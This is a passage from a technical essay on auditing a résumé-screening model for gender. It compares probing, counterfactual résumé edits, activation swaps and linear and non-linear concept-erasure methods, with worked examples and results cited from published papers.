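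In another version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and the bits this takes count directly toward the code length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this often gives much looser results, although Voita and Titov found that the two versions agreed. The online version is also easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applied the online version to classifiers trained to hide demographic attributes.

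For the screener, the most useful comparison is between the model before and after training. If an MLP reaches the same AUROC on both but needs a much longer message afterwards, training has made gender harder to extract without removing it. But the message length measures how hard gender is for the probe to extract, and the model's later layers may already have weights that decode it easily.

### A comparison without a refitted linear probe

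*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared several ways of reading an answer from a language model's activations. It tested them on six models and 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, for a total of 72 model-task pairs. A method succeeded if the correct answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases.

The simplest method, the logit lens, passes an activation from an intermediate layer through the model's own output step, as if it came from the last layer. It succeeded in 61 combinations. The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each number to make the activation more like one from the last layer, and it added one combination. An MLP probe added five, and no method worked for the remaining five. (The categories seem to overlap slightly, since one model's first-letter task appears both as the tuned lens's success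 and among the MLP's.)

A control task prevented six false positives. When the task was to name an object's colour, the MLP had the correct answer in its top ten for 82–88% of cases across the six models, but an MLP trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%. There are few common colours, so a probe can do well by always listing the most frequent ones. Nadaf required the MLP to beat its control by at least five percentage points, and on the colour task it didn't do so in any of the six models. On the first-letter task in one model, the MLP scored 91%, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

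The MLP's additional successes don't establish non-linear encoding, although Nadaf interprets them as evidence of it, because a logit lens is not a refitted linear probe. It reads only the directions that the output step uses. Suppose an activation has two numbers, gender is the second, and the output step reads only the first. A refitted linear probe would read gender perfectly even though the logit lens would miss it. The tuned lens doesn't solve the problem, because Nadaf fitted it to imitate the last layer, not to find the answer. Some of the five answers that only the MLP found might therefore be linearly readable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has the same weakness, because it treats a large gap between an MLP and the logit lens as a sign of non-linear encoding.

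The five failures are weak evidence that the answers were absent. Each task had only 60 to 95 examples, so the MLP learned from at most 76 distinct inputs. Nadaf found that adding a vector to the activations could make the models give these answers, but the probes read activations from runs without the vector, in which the models may not have computed the answers.

### When the variable is badly chosen

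Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to produce legal moves in Othello, a board game played with black and white discs on 64 squares. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) fitted linear probes and non-linear ones (MLPs) to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the MLPs' error rate was 26.2% on an untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one, while the linear probes were close to random. This looked like evidence that the model stored the board non-linearly.

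*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained on these labels were highly accurate by layer 4.

The two results fit together because colour is a product. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A disc's colour is then m·t, with +1 for black. A layer that holds t and m has the same structure as the code (c, zc). Over a whole game, a linear probe can barely separate black discs from white ones, but an MLP can do so by multiplying t and m. The original MLP probes correctly showed that the activations determined each disc's colour, but the model was tracking whether each disc was "mine" or "yours".

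If an MLP can detect gender from the screener's activations, the auditor should look for a second variable that explains the result. She could fit separate linear probes to senior and junior applicants, or one probe for "senior woman or junior man". If these work, the model may be storing that combination rather than gender itself. The screener could still use gender, since the next layer can compute it with only two neurons.

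### Why failure never proves absence

If all the non-linear probes fail too, gender could still be encoded, because for any limit on the probes' complexity there is a code that they miss. One example is a parity code, which uses k numbers, each +1 or −1. The first k − 1 are chosen at random, and the last is set so that the product of all k is +1 for women and −1 for men. Gender then depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd. The product code is the case k = 2, and the earlier code with seniority and a degree is the case k = 3.

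Any k − 1 of these k numbers behave like independent coin flips for both women and men. Every average, covariance or other statistic that combines fewer than k of them is therefore the same for both groups. A quadratic probe fails when k is 3 or more, and a cubic probe fails when k is 4 or more. Nearest-neighbour probes also do badly, because two activations that differ in only one of the k numbers belong to opposite groups.

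An MLP can easily represent a parity of k numbers in an activation, but it may not be able to learn it, because it has to find the right k numbers. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion sets of three and 10¹⁶ sets of five. Searching these sets is a bigger obstacle than getting enough data. A wrong set predicts each applicant's gender correctly only half the time, so about 60 résumés would be enough to rule out nearly all the wrong sets of five, if someone could check them all.

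*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports that neural networks do learn such parities, but that on small problems they need about n^O(k) training steps, where n is the number of inputs. This nearly matches theoretical lower bounds for a broad class of learning methods. The networks make steady progress internally, but their loss and error don't show it until late in training, when they improve abruptly. An auditor who stops training a probe when its loss stops improving, as *Heard but Not Heeded* did, could therefore stop just before the probe succeeds.

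One might reply that the screener faces the same limits. It can use gender from this layer only if its later layers can decode it, and those layers have a fixed size and were also trained by gradient descent. A code too difficult for any reasonable probe should be too difficult for them as well. The known examples give this reply some support, since a quadratic probe can read or nearly read the codes in Fel and colleagues' small networks, the BlueDot puzzle and Othello-GPT. A code as difficult as the parity of ten numbers is unlikely to develop by accident.

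But the later layers have an advantage over the auditor's probe, because they were trained together with the layers that write the code. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, the code grew stronger as the later block learned to read it, whereas a new probe has to learn to read a finished code. The screener was also probably trained on far more examples than the auditor has. A developer who wanted to hide gender could choose a parity by hand and build the decoder into the later layers. And the reply applies only to what the model can use. Someone who obtains the activations might recover gender from a code that no later layer reads.

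The auditor can reduce the screener's advantage by starting a probe from a copy of its later layers. She would replace their output with a prediction of gender and continue training the copy, so the probe starts with any decoder the screener already has. If this probe and the others all fail, and the others could detect a weak product code that she had added, the screener probably doesn't decode gender from that layer. The layer could still encode gender in a way that these probes didn't find with the résumés she had.

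## How to test whether the model uses the variable

Claim (d) is that changing only an applicant's gender would not change the screener's output. No probe can settle this, because a probe only relates activations to gender and leaves out the layers that turn those activations into a score. To find out whether those layers respond to gender, the auditor has to change something in the résumé or inside the network and see whether the output changes.

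Models often encode variables that their task doesn't need. For example, a company usually builds a résumé screener from a general language model, which has learned to track gender because gender helps to predict pronouns. Training that model to score résumés doesn't necessarily remove this information. Fel and colleagues credit the distinction between encoded and used information to several earlier papers, including Ravichander and colleagues' *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), which discusses variables that a model encodes despite their being irrelevant to its task.

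### Changing only the gender on the résumé

The simplest test needs no access to activations. The auditor copies each test résumé, changes the name, pronouns and other disclosures to indicate the other gender, and compares the two scores. If the screener always gives the same text the same score, a single pair with different scores proves that the output depends on something she changed.

A change in the score may not be due to gender. Replacing "Maria" with "Liam" can also change the applicant's apparent age or nationality, so she should check how much the score moves when she replaces one woman's name with another. Fel and colleagues used a similar control on image classifiers trained to rely on particular parts of a picture. They trained one classifier to recognise chainsaws from the wood. Covering the wood lowered its chainsaw score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed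 it. They compared these effects with the effect of covering an equal area elsewhere in the image.

Gender can affect the scores even when the average change is zero. The earlier screener favours senior men and junior women, so turning women's résumés into men's raises the scores of senior applicants and lowers those of junior applicants by the same amount. The average change is zero, even though every decision reverses. The auditor should also report the average absolute change and give results for separate groups of applicants.

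A null result applies only to the cues she edited and the résumés she tried. If both copies mention the women's rowing team, the screener may treat both applicants as women. Gender might also matter only for borderline applicants, who may be rare in her sample. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across 400 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 0.05 points either side of the average, so the test could also miss an average effect smaller than that.

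For many variables, nobody knows how to edit a text so that only the variable changes. Harmfulness is a clear case, since a request can't become harmless and otherwise stay the same. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give this difficulty as the reason researchers turned to changing activations instead of text. To get a case where the edit was possible, they built an artificial dataset in which a model predicts whether a sentence contains a number word, such as "fifteen", and sentences with number words are longer. They could then change a sentence's length without changing its number words and measure how much the model's predicted probability changed.

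### Accuracy that would be impossible without the variable

A model's accuracy is sometimes enough to prove that it uses the variable. Suppose recruiters' ratings depend only on seniority, gender and chance, and the pool contains equal numbers of applicants from each of the four combinations of seniority and gender. The table shows the share of each group that receives a high rating.

| | Men | Women |
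|---|---|---|
| Senior | 90% | 40% |
| Junior | 40% | 10% |

A screener that uses only seniority does best by predicting "high" for senior applicants, which is right 65% of the time, and "low" for junior ones, which is right 75% of the time. Its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. A screener that also uses gender can predict "low" for senior women and reach 75%. If a screener is right 73% of the time on a large enough set of new résumés, it must be using gender. With 1,000 résumés, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so 73% would be barely convincing.

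A score below the limit doesn't show whether the model uses gender, because a screener with an accuracy of 69% may be using gender and making other mistakes. The limit is also useless when gender doesn't change the best prediction. If 60% of senior women received high ratings instead of 40%, the best accuracy would be 75% with or without gender. Gender would still improve the predicted probabilities, so comparing cross-entropy losses could detect its use.

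It is hard to know the highest accuracy possible without the variable. Fel and colleagues could calculate it for their small network because they had generated the data. The network's accuracy just after a linear removal was 0.80, above the 0.652 possible without the variable. For a real screener, the auditor can only train the best model she can without gender, and another model might beat it by making better use of experience. Real résumés also contain career breaks, hobbies and other proxies for gender. With these, a model can be almost as accurate without an explicit mention of gender as with one, which leaves almost no gap to test.

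Kumar and colleagues propose instead measuring the errors that a model makes because it uses the variable. If most highly rated applicants are men, a screener that relies on gender will do badly on highly rated women and poorly rated men, where the usual pattern fails. Their "spuriousness score" compares the screener's accuracy on those applicants with that of a "clean" model that doesn't use gender. If the screener gets 60% right and the clean model 80%, the score is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25. They train the clean model on examples that all have the same value of the variable, such as résumés from men only, so that the variable can't help with the task.

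On the artificial sentences, this score correlated at 0.83 with the direct measure from changing sentence length. It is a reasonable substitute when editing is impossible, but the clean model learns from fewer examples, which alone can make the two accuracies differ. The score also uses an absolute value, so a screener that does better than the clean model scores above zero too.

### Removing the variable from the activations

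*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), tests whether a model uses a variable by removing it from a layer's activations with INLP and measuring performance on the main task. It treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using the variable. This inference holds only if INLP removes little besides the variable, and Kumar and colleagues show that it often removes much more.

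A probe can put weight on other features even when gender's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This has been proved for max-margin probes, which choose the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic probes approach the same boundary if they train for long enough on classes that a linear boundary can separate. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, m for experience and p for gender, with positive p for women. The screener ignores gender. It uses m as the score and interviews everyone whose score is above zero.

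| Applicant | m | p | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman B | −1 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Man A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Man B | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

A probe on p alone separates women from men perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the applicants nearest its boundary, woman A and man A, also differ in experience. A probe that weights m and p equally has a margin of √2, about 1.41, so max-margin training selects it. Projecting out its direction replaces m with (m − p)/2. The screener's score now depends on gender as much as on experience, and woman A loses her interview. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the screener had been using gender. A second round of removal would reduce every activation to zero.

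Kumar and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. The first projection either mixes the two kinds of feature or damages only the task features. Later projections can't undo this, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the activation. The proofs assume that the network is frozen and stores the two kinds of feature in separate numbers, conditions that should make removal easier than it is in practice.

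Their experiments drop these assumptions. They trained clean classifiers, which did not use the variable to be removed, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. They used the artificial sentences and three real datasets, where the variables were negation words, the gender of a tweet's author and the author's race. On the artificial sentences, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. Whenever the variable and the task label were correlated, it also reduced accuracy to 50% on the negation data and to below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

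Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one run on the artificial sentences, the removal caused a classifier that had ignored length to start using it. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions and see whether performance falls as much. This shows whether removing *any* directions would hurt performance, but it doesn't catch the error in the example. In an activation of 1,000 numbers, removing a random direction removes about a thousandth of the experience signal on average, whereas removing the probe's direction removed half. Removing the probe's direction would therefore look far more harmful than the control, even though the screener never used gender.

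A better control builds on Kumar and colleagues' recommendation to run the removal on a clean model as a sanity check. The auditor could train a second screener on résumés from one gender, apply the same removal to it, and measure how far its performance falls. Only a clearly larger fall in the real screener's performance would suggest that it uses gender.

She can also choose a better direction. In the four-applicant example, the averages are (0, 2) for women and (0, −2) for men, so projecting out the difference between them removes p and leaves experience unchanged. This works because experience and gender are uncorrelated in the example. When they are correlated, the difference in averages also includes experience, and she needs a balanced sample or pairs of edited résumés to estimate the gender direction. Fel and colleagues estimated their background direction from 64 birds that each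 appeared on both land and water. With DINOv2's weights frozen, a penalty along that direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direction of a logistic probe.

A null result after removal can also be misleading, because the removal may leave a copy of gender at another token position, or a later layer may recompute it from the name. If the auditor removes gender from one place at a time, the remaining copies can compensate, so that no single removal changes the output. She should therefore also remove it from many layers and positions at once, although this does more damage to other features.

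The most serious problem with linear removal here is that training has already removed the variable's linear trace, so the test will find almost no effect whether or not the model uses the variable. In the earlier product code (c, zc), where c is seniority and z is gender, women and men have the same average activation. LEACE therefore leaves every activation unchanged, and INLP stops at once because its probe does no better than chance. The output stays the same even if the next layer multiplies the two numbers and bases the whole score on gender.

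### Swapping activations between applicants

The auditor can also replace an activation instead of removing gender from it. She runs the model on a woman's résumé and on a copy in which only the gender is changed, then takes the activation at layer 20 and the last token from one run and inserts it into the other. If the score moves towards the score from the run the activation came from, the activation carries something that differs between the two résumés and affects the score. Because the résumés differ only in gender, she doesn't need a probe or a direction.

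She would learn nothing new from swapping the activations at every position in layer 20, because the later layers would then compute exactly the other résumé's score. By swapping only some of them, she can find which activations carry the effect of gender on the score.

A swap can miss the variable's effect if the model holds redundant copies of it. Suppose a later neuron switches on if either of two positions signals "woman". Replacing one of those signals in a woman's résumé has no effect, because the other keeps the neuron on, but inserting one into a man's résumé switches it on. The auditor should therefore run each swap in both directions and also swap several positions at once.

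A swap can also create a combination that no real résumé produces, such as a male name at one position and the activation for "she" at another. Later layers may react to this contradiction rather than to gender. Swapping activations between the résumés of two applicants with the same gender but different names gives a rough estimate of how much the score moves for reasons unrelated to gender.

If the auditor has no edited pairs, she can try to swap only the part of the activation that encodes gender, but the result then depends on how she defines that part. To change a probe's reading by Δ, Bhardwaj and colleagues added (Δ/‖w‖²)w to their robot's activations, where w is the vector of the probe's weights. Suppose a layer holds h₁ = g + s and h₂ = s, where s is experience and g is +1 for women and −1 for men. The probe h₁ − h₂, with weights (1, −1), reads gender perfectly. Changing a man's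 reading to a woman's requires Δ = 2, so the formula adds (1, −1) to the activation.

Suppose the screener's score is h₁ + h₂ = g + 2s. Actually changing the applicant from a man to a woman adds (2, 0) to the activation and 2 points to the score. The probe-based change adds nothing to the score, because its two parts cancel. The auditor would see the probe's reading change exactly as intended while the score stayed the same, which falsely suggests that the screener doesn't use gender. If experience and gender are independent, the difference between the groups' average activations is (2, 0), and moving the activation along that direction gives the right answer.

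### When the swap may use any function

Moving along a single direction also fails for the product code (c, zc). If the auditor replaces applicant A's second number with applicant B's, later layers decode B's gender only when A and B have the same seniority, which happens half the time in a balanced pool.

She could allow a non-linear swap, in which a function translates the activation into new coordinates, one of which is gender. She replaces that coordinate and translates back. For the code (c, zc), the function would return c and the product of the two numbers, and the swap would work every time. But if she can choose any reversible function, the test can also give a positive result for a screener that ignores gender.

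Suppose a layer holds seniority and gender as (c, z), where z is ±1, and the screener's score is c. The auditor suspects that the screener instead stores gender and a "match" variable, u = zc, and multiplies them to get the score. Her procedure gives the right score on every real résumé, because z·zc = c. To test it, she translates (c, z) into (z, zc), flips the sign of the gender coordinate, holds the match variable fixed, and translates back. The result is (−c, −z), so the score changes sign as she predicted. The test succeeds for every applicant, even though gender has no effect on this screener's score.

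Her function made the error possible because reversing gender while holding u fixed also reverses seniority. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) is named for this problem. Tests restricted to linear functions miss some real uses of a variable, but removing the restriction entirely can let a test succeed even when the model doesn't use the variable.

An auditor can expose the false result by comparing it with the effect of editing the résumé. Changing gender in the text turns (c, z) into (c, −z) and does not change the score. Bhardwaj and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of steerability, which measures how far the output after an intervention differs from the output on an input where the variable really has the new value. An auditor who learns a non-linear function should test it the same way on résumés that she did not use to fit it.

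### Non-use with and without encoding

In the last-layer bird experiment, Fel and colleagues tested the network on 256 birds, each shown once on land and once on water, which amounted to a counterfactual-input test. After ordinary training, the network's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. When they trained the whole network with penalties, applied at the last layer, on how much the output relied on the background, that accuracy rose to between 93% and 97.7%.

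These figures limit how often the background could have changed the network's label. If the network labels a bird differently on land and on water, one of the two labels must be wrong. With a worst-group accuracy of 97.7%, the network mislabels at most 2.3% of birds on each background, so the label can change for at most 4.6% of birds. At 93% accuracy, the limit is 14%. The background may still have shifted the network's scores slightly without changing the label. Each combination of bird type and background has only 128 images, so differences of a few points between penalties mean little.

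The penalties had very different effects on what the layer encoded. Three measured only how much the output changes when the activation moves along the background direction. After training with these, the original probe still detected the background with an AUROC near 1.0. The most accurate penalties brought that probe close to chance, and a refitted non-linear probe also failed. Fel and colleagues interpret this as erasure, although the more detailed training record described earlier showed only a partial loss. In both cases, the network had largely stopped relying on the background, which the probe results alone could not have shown.

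Runs with DINOv2's own weights frozen are clearer evidence for the same point, because training could change only the output stage. All seven penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original probe worked as well as before. Projection, LEACE and INLP achieved similar accuracy but left the original probe near chance.

Fel and colleagues prove that, for a linear output w·z + b on fixed activations z, all of their reliance measures are zero exactly when w·v = 0, where v is the background direction. In that case, moving the activation along v doesn't change the output. For example, if an activation holds (bird, background) and the output's weights are (1, 0), a probe with weights (0, 1) reads the background perfectly even though the background doesn't affect the output.

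Erasure alone would have been weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the background. Fel and colleagues argue that if a probe more powerful than the output stage can't recover the background, the output stage has no information about it. But a last layer could hold only whether the bird matches its background, in which case no probe could recover the background and the network would still get half of the images wrong. The high accuracy on all four combinations of bird and background rules this out.

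### The argument that layers read linearly

If linear probes can't detect gender in a model's activations, that alone might show that the model doesn't use it. Each part of a transformer, the usual design for language models, begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. If no weighted sum reveals gender, perhaps no later layer can use it.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give the most developed version of the premise. They point out that attention copies information between positions through a linear map, and that the final step uses another to turn activations into token scores. They prove that if a model decodes a feature through a linear map, the relevant information lies in the same subspace in every context. This is because, if w·h gives the feature, only the part of h along w affects its value. But the theorem assumes that a linear map decodes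 the feature, so it does not show that a model uses only such features.

Saurez and colleagues report a counterexample in their own experiment. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so the linear probe recovered some information, but the model was plainly using information that the probe missed. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe worked too. Saurez and colleagues conclude that a model with a non-linear output can develop linear structure but doesn't have to.

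An ordinary transformer applies many non-linear steps before its linear output step. Its MLP blocks pass weighted sums through non-linear neurons, and two such neurons were enough to decode the product code. Attention computes its weights from products of activations at different positions, and normalisation divides each activation by its overall size. So if any of these steps comes after layer 20 of the screener, the shortcut fails there, as it did in the bird network after LEACE.

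The argument is much stronger at a layer followed only by a weighted sum, because if women and men have the same average activation there, they also have the same average output. In Fel and colleagues' control with a linear output, the network could not use the surviving code to improve its predictions. But changing gender can still affect the output when the averages are equal. Suppose women in the test pool average one more point for experience than men, and the screener deducts one point from every woman. The average scores are equal and a linear probe on the score does not detect gender, yet changing a man's résumé to a woman's lowers its score by one point.

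The auditor can avoid this by testing for the linear zero on edited pairs, where both versions of each résumé contain the same experience. If the average activations are the same for both versions, and the model computes the score from those activations using only a weighted sum, then changing gender has no effect on the score on average. Individual effects can still cancel out, as they do for the screener that favours senior men and junior women, so she also needs to look at how the score changes within each pair.

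## What it takes to show that the variable is absent

Claim (c), in its strict form, is that a layer's activations are statistically independent of gender, meaning they have the same distribution for women and men. Any region of activation space must then contain the same proportion of the women as of the men.

Independence is much more valuable than linear guardedness because it carries over to later layers. If an erased activation e is independent of gender, so is every function of e. A later layer whose only input is e therefore can't recover gender, even if someone retrains it.

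To show that an activation is independent of a variable, an auditor needs an argument about how the network produces the activation. A list of failed probes isn't enough, because the activation could always encode the variable in a more complicated way that none of them detects. For example, a layer that outputs the same numbers for every applicant is independent of gender, and the auditor can know this without probing it. The methods below are meant to guarantee independence while keeping the other information in the activation.

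An invertible removal step can't guarantee that the variable is absent, since anyone who knows the step can undo it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested this on a language model's final-layer activations. Before removal, new probes could tell toxic prompts from non-toxic ones with 86.8% accuracy. An invertible method that matches the two groups' averages and covariances reduced this to 71.3%. When the researchers applied the method's inverse, new probes reached 84.9%.

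### From kernels to whole distributions

Early attempts at non-linear erasure used kernels. A kernel method computes many non-linear features of an activation, such as products of its numbers, and then applies a linear method to those features. *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended linear erasure in this way. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this protects against probes that take a weighted sum of the features, but not against probes that apply another non-linear function to them.

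In the earlier product code (c, zc), c is seniority and z is gender. If the features are these two numbers and their product, (c, zc, z), linear erasure deletes the third feature and leaves the first two, and a reader can still recover z by multiplying them.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare whole distributions instead. Their method, LEOPARD, projects activations onto fewer dimensions and trains the projection to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. If k measures the similarity of two activations, then

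MMD² = average k between two women + average k between two men − 2 × average k between a woman and a man

With a Gaussian k, which falls smoothly with distance, the MMD of two populations is zero only if their distributions are identical. In the product code, let k be exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two activations. Two women have the same activation half of the time, with a similarity of 1, and are otherwise at d² = 8, with a similarity of 0.14. The average is 0.57, and it is the same for two men. A woman and a man are always at d² = 4, with a similarity of 0.37. MMD² is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, so MMD detects a difference that linear probes miss.

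However, a projection can only discard directions, so to remove a non-linear code, LEOPARD may have to discard many of them, along with any other information they carry. It also works poorly on strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a version of LEACE first.

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a small network to transform the activations, so it is not limited to projections. It minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared strengths of the links between functions of the activation and functions of gender. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC of a population is zero only if activation and gender are independent. Other terms reward the network for keeping links to the original activation and to the task labels, if the developer has them. Obliviator repeats this training many times, and between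 rounds it rearranges the activations to make the useful information easier to preserve.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* keeps the HSIC penalty but uses reconstruction to preserve other information. An encoder turns the activation h into e, and a decoder reconstructs h from e and the applicant's gender. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between e and gender. If the reconstruction is exact, e has lost no information except gender. The paper proves that when reconstruction is exact and e is independent of gender, no other function of h that is independent of gender retains more information about h. The proof assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of gender, which is false if, for example, women have more career breaks.

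These guarantees apply only to a map whose population MMD or HSIC is zero. Training lowers a finite-sample estimate of that quantity and usually stops above zero, so an auditor who wants to rely on one of these theorems must still measure how close the trained map came to zero.

### What attackers recovered

All three methods have been tested on BERT's activations for short biographies. Before erasure, non-linear probes predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 53.5% of the time.

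| Method | Attackers | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | MLPs, average of five runs | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | MLPs, average of five runs | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | Five-layer MLPs, best of three | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Five-layer MLPs, best of three | about 56% | about 61% |
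| Reconstruction plus independence | Five-layer MLPs, best of three | about 56% | about 74% |

The last three rows come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, which reran Obliviator for comparison. It reports the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. On activations from a LLaMA model, the paper's own method kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but attackers still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy.

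None of these results shows independence. Even LEOPARD's 54.1% is probably above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested on about 100,000 biographies, so the standard error is 0.16 points and the result is nearly four standard errors above guessing. The remaining signal is tiny and may not matter in practice.

Different measures can also rank the methods differently. Gender accuracy was lower after LEOPARD (54.1%) than after FaRM, an older non-linear method (58.8%). But the description length for gender, which is longer when gender is harder to extract, favored FaRM, at 237,000 bits to LEOPARD's 194,000. On tweets, where the variable was the author's race and guessing is right half of the time, LEOPARD both removed race less well and did more damage to sentiment accuracy. Attackers predicted race with 57.2% accuracy after LEOPARD and 53.7% after FaRM, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8%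 to 70.2% with LEOPARD and 73.9% with FaRM.

The choice of attackers can reverse the conclusion. Akbari and colleagues used the best of ten attackers, three MLPs and seven support vector machines (SVMs), a kind of kernel classifier. When they tried to erase gender in one step with a deeper network, the MLPs did no better than chance, but an SVM with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. After they reduced the number of dimensions, new MLPs did about as well as the SVM. The first MLPs had failed because they were hard to train, and someone who used only those would have reported a successful erasure.

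With the full method, Akbari and colleagues brought the best attacker close to chance on every dataset, whereas the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 points above chance. They also found that a five-layer MLP's accuracy fell almost to chance even on the examples it was trained on. This is stronger evidence than a failure on new examples, because the MLP could have succeeded just by memorising. But the result still depends on the probe, since, as they point out, a sufficiently flexible one can memorise any set of distinct activations.

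### How much information can survive

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of an activation can remain once gender is completely gone. It assumes that activations take finitely many values and that no value occurs for both genders. If e is independent of gender, then

I(e;h) ≤ H(h|g)

The left side is the information that e retains about the original activation h. The right side is the uncertainty about h that remains for someone who knows the gender g. Suppose a layer has four equally common values, one for senior women, one for junior women, one for senior men and one for junior men. The layer holds 2 bits, and gender accounts for 1 of them, so e can retain at most 1 bit. A map that outputs 1 for both senior groups and 0 for both junior groups reaches this limit.

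The paper requires the women's and men's distributions to be permutations of each other (the same probabilities, possibly in a different order) to reach the limit, because the map must keep different activations of the same gender apart while giving both genders the same distribution of outputs. For example, if women's activations have probabilities of 75% and 25% and men's have 50% and 50%, no fixed one-to-one matching can make the two output distributions the same.

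The paper says the limit is then out of reach, but this seems too strong, because a map that uses randomness can reach it. Suppose the map has three outputs, with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. It splits the women's common activation at random between the first two outputs and sends the rare one to the third. It sends one of the men's activations to the first output and splits the other at random between the second and third. The outputs then have the same distribution for both genders, and anyone who knows the applicant's gender can still work out the original activation from the output.

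The amount of information that survives doesn't show whether that information is useful. In the seniority example, a map could output 1 for senior women and junior men, and 0 for junior women and senior men. This map also retains 1 bit and is independent of gender, but nothing about seniority can be inferred from its output. As with the earlier screener that favours senior men and junior women, changing any applicant's gender reverses the output, even though the erasure was perfect.

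Reconstruction and independence together don't rule out this map. A decoder that is given the gender can undo the pairing, so both parts of the loss are zero. To prove that its decoder can change gender and leave everything else unchanged, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* adds an assumption that excludes such pairings. The assumption fails here because senior and junior applicants are equally common. An auditor who has established independence should therefore still compare the scores of edited résumés.

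In simulations with a known distribution, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* removed the variable completely. It kept as much other information as theoretically possible when the groups' distributions matched, but lost more when they didn't. LEACE and INLP kept much of the other information but leaked information about the variable, while FaRM and a similar method removed the variable and most of the other information too. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, so the guarantee of complete removal depended on how accurate those estimates were.

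### When the rating depends on gender

If gender and the rating are correlated, removing gender completely must make predictions of the rating less accurate. Suppose again that there are equal numbers of women and men, that 70% of the women and 30% of the men receive a high rating, and that a layer holds only the applicant's gender and rating. Before erasure, a later layer can predict every rating correctly.

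After complete erasure, any prediction from this layer must be "high" for the same share q of women and men. At least |0.7 − q| of the predictions for women must then be wrong, and at least |0.3 − q| of those for men. The average of these is at least 0.2, so accuracy can't exceed 80%. In general, with equal numbers of women and men, the unavoidable error is half the gap between their true rates of "high".

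The following map reaches 80% by sending some applicants to a middle value at random.

| Output | Women | Men | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30%, all rated high | 30%, all rated high | 100% |
| Middle | 40%, all rated high | 40%, all rated low | 50% |
| Bottom | 30%, all rated low | 30%, all rated low | 100% |

Each output is equally common among women and men, so it carries no information about gender. The map retains 0.88 bits, which is the limit. A fixed map that merges highly rated women with poorly rated men, and poorly rated women with highly rated men, also retains 0.88 bits, but predicting the rating from its output succeeds only half the time.

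Akbari and colleagues measured this loss on tweets by varying how strongly the author's race was associated with sentiment. They erased race until attackers predicted it with 55% accuracy. When both sentiments had the same racial mix, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. They attribute the larger loss to a biased estimate of the dependence, but the calculation above suggests that the loss from complete erasure would grow even with a perfect estimate.

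The information lost in erasing a variable can be limited to what overlaps with it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a simulation with three hidden numbers, one of which was correlated with the variable. After erasure, attackers trying to recover the variable did no better than chance, however strong the correlation was. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly readable, while the correlated one became harder to recover as the correlation increased.

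### Absent from one position or from the whole model

Even a proof that a set of activations is independent of gender covers only those activations. The methods above work on activations that researchers had already extracted from a model, usually one list of numbers per text. The screener could represent gender in many other places.

| Where gender is absent | What must hold | What could still bring gender back |
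|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token position | The activation there is independent of gender. | Attention to other positions, or a connection that skips the erased step |
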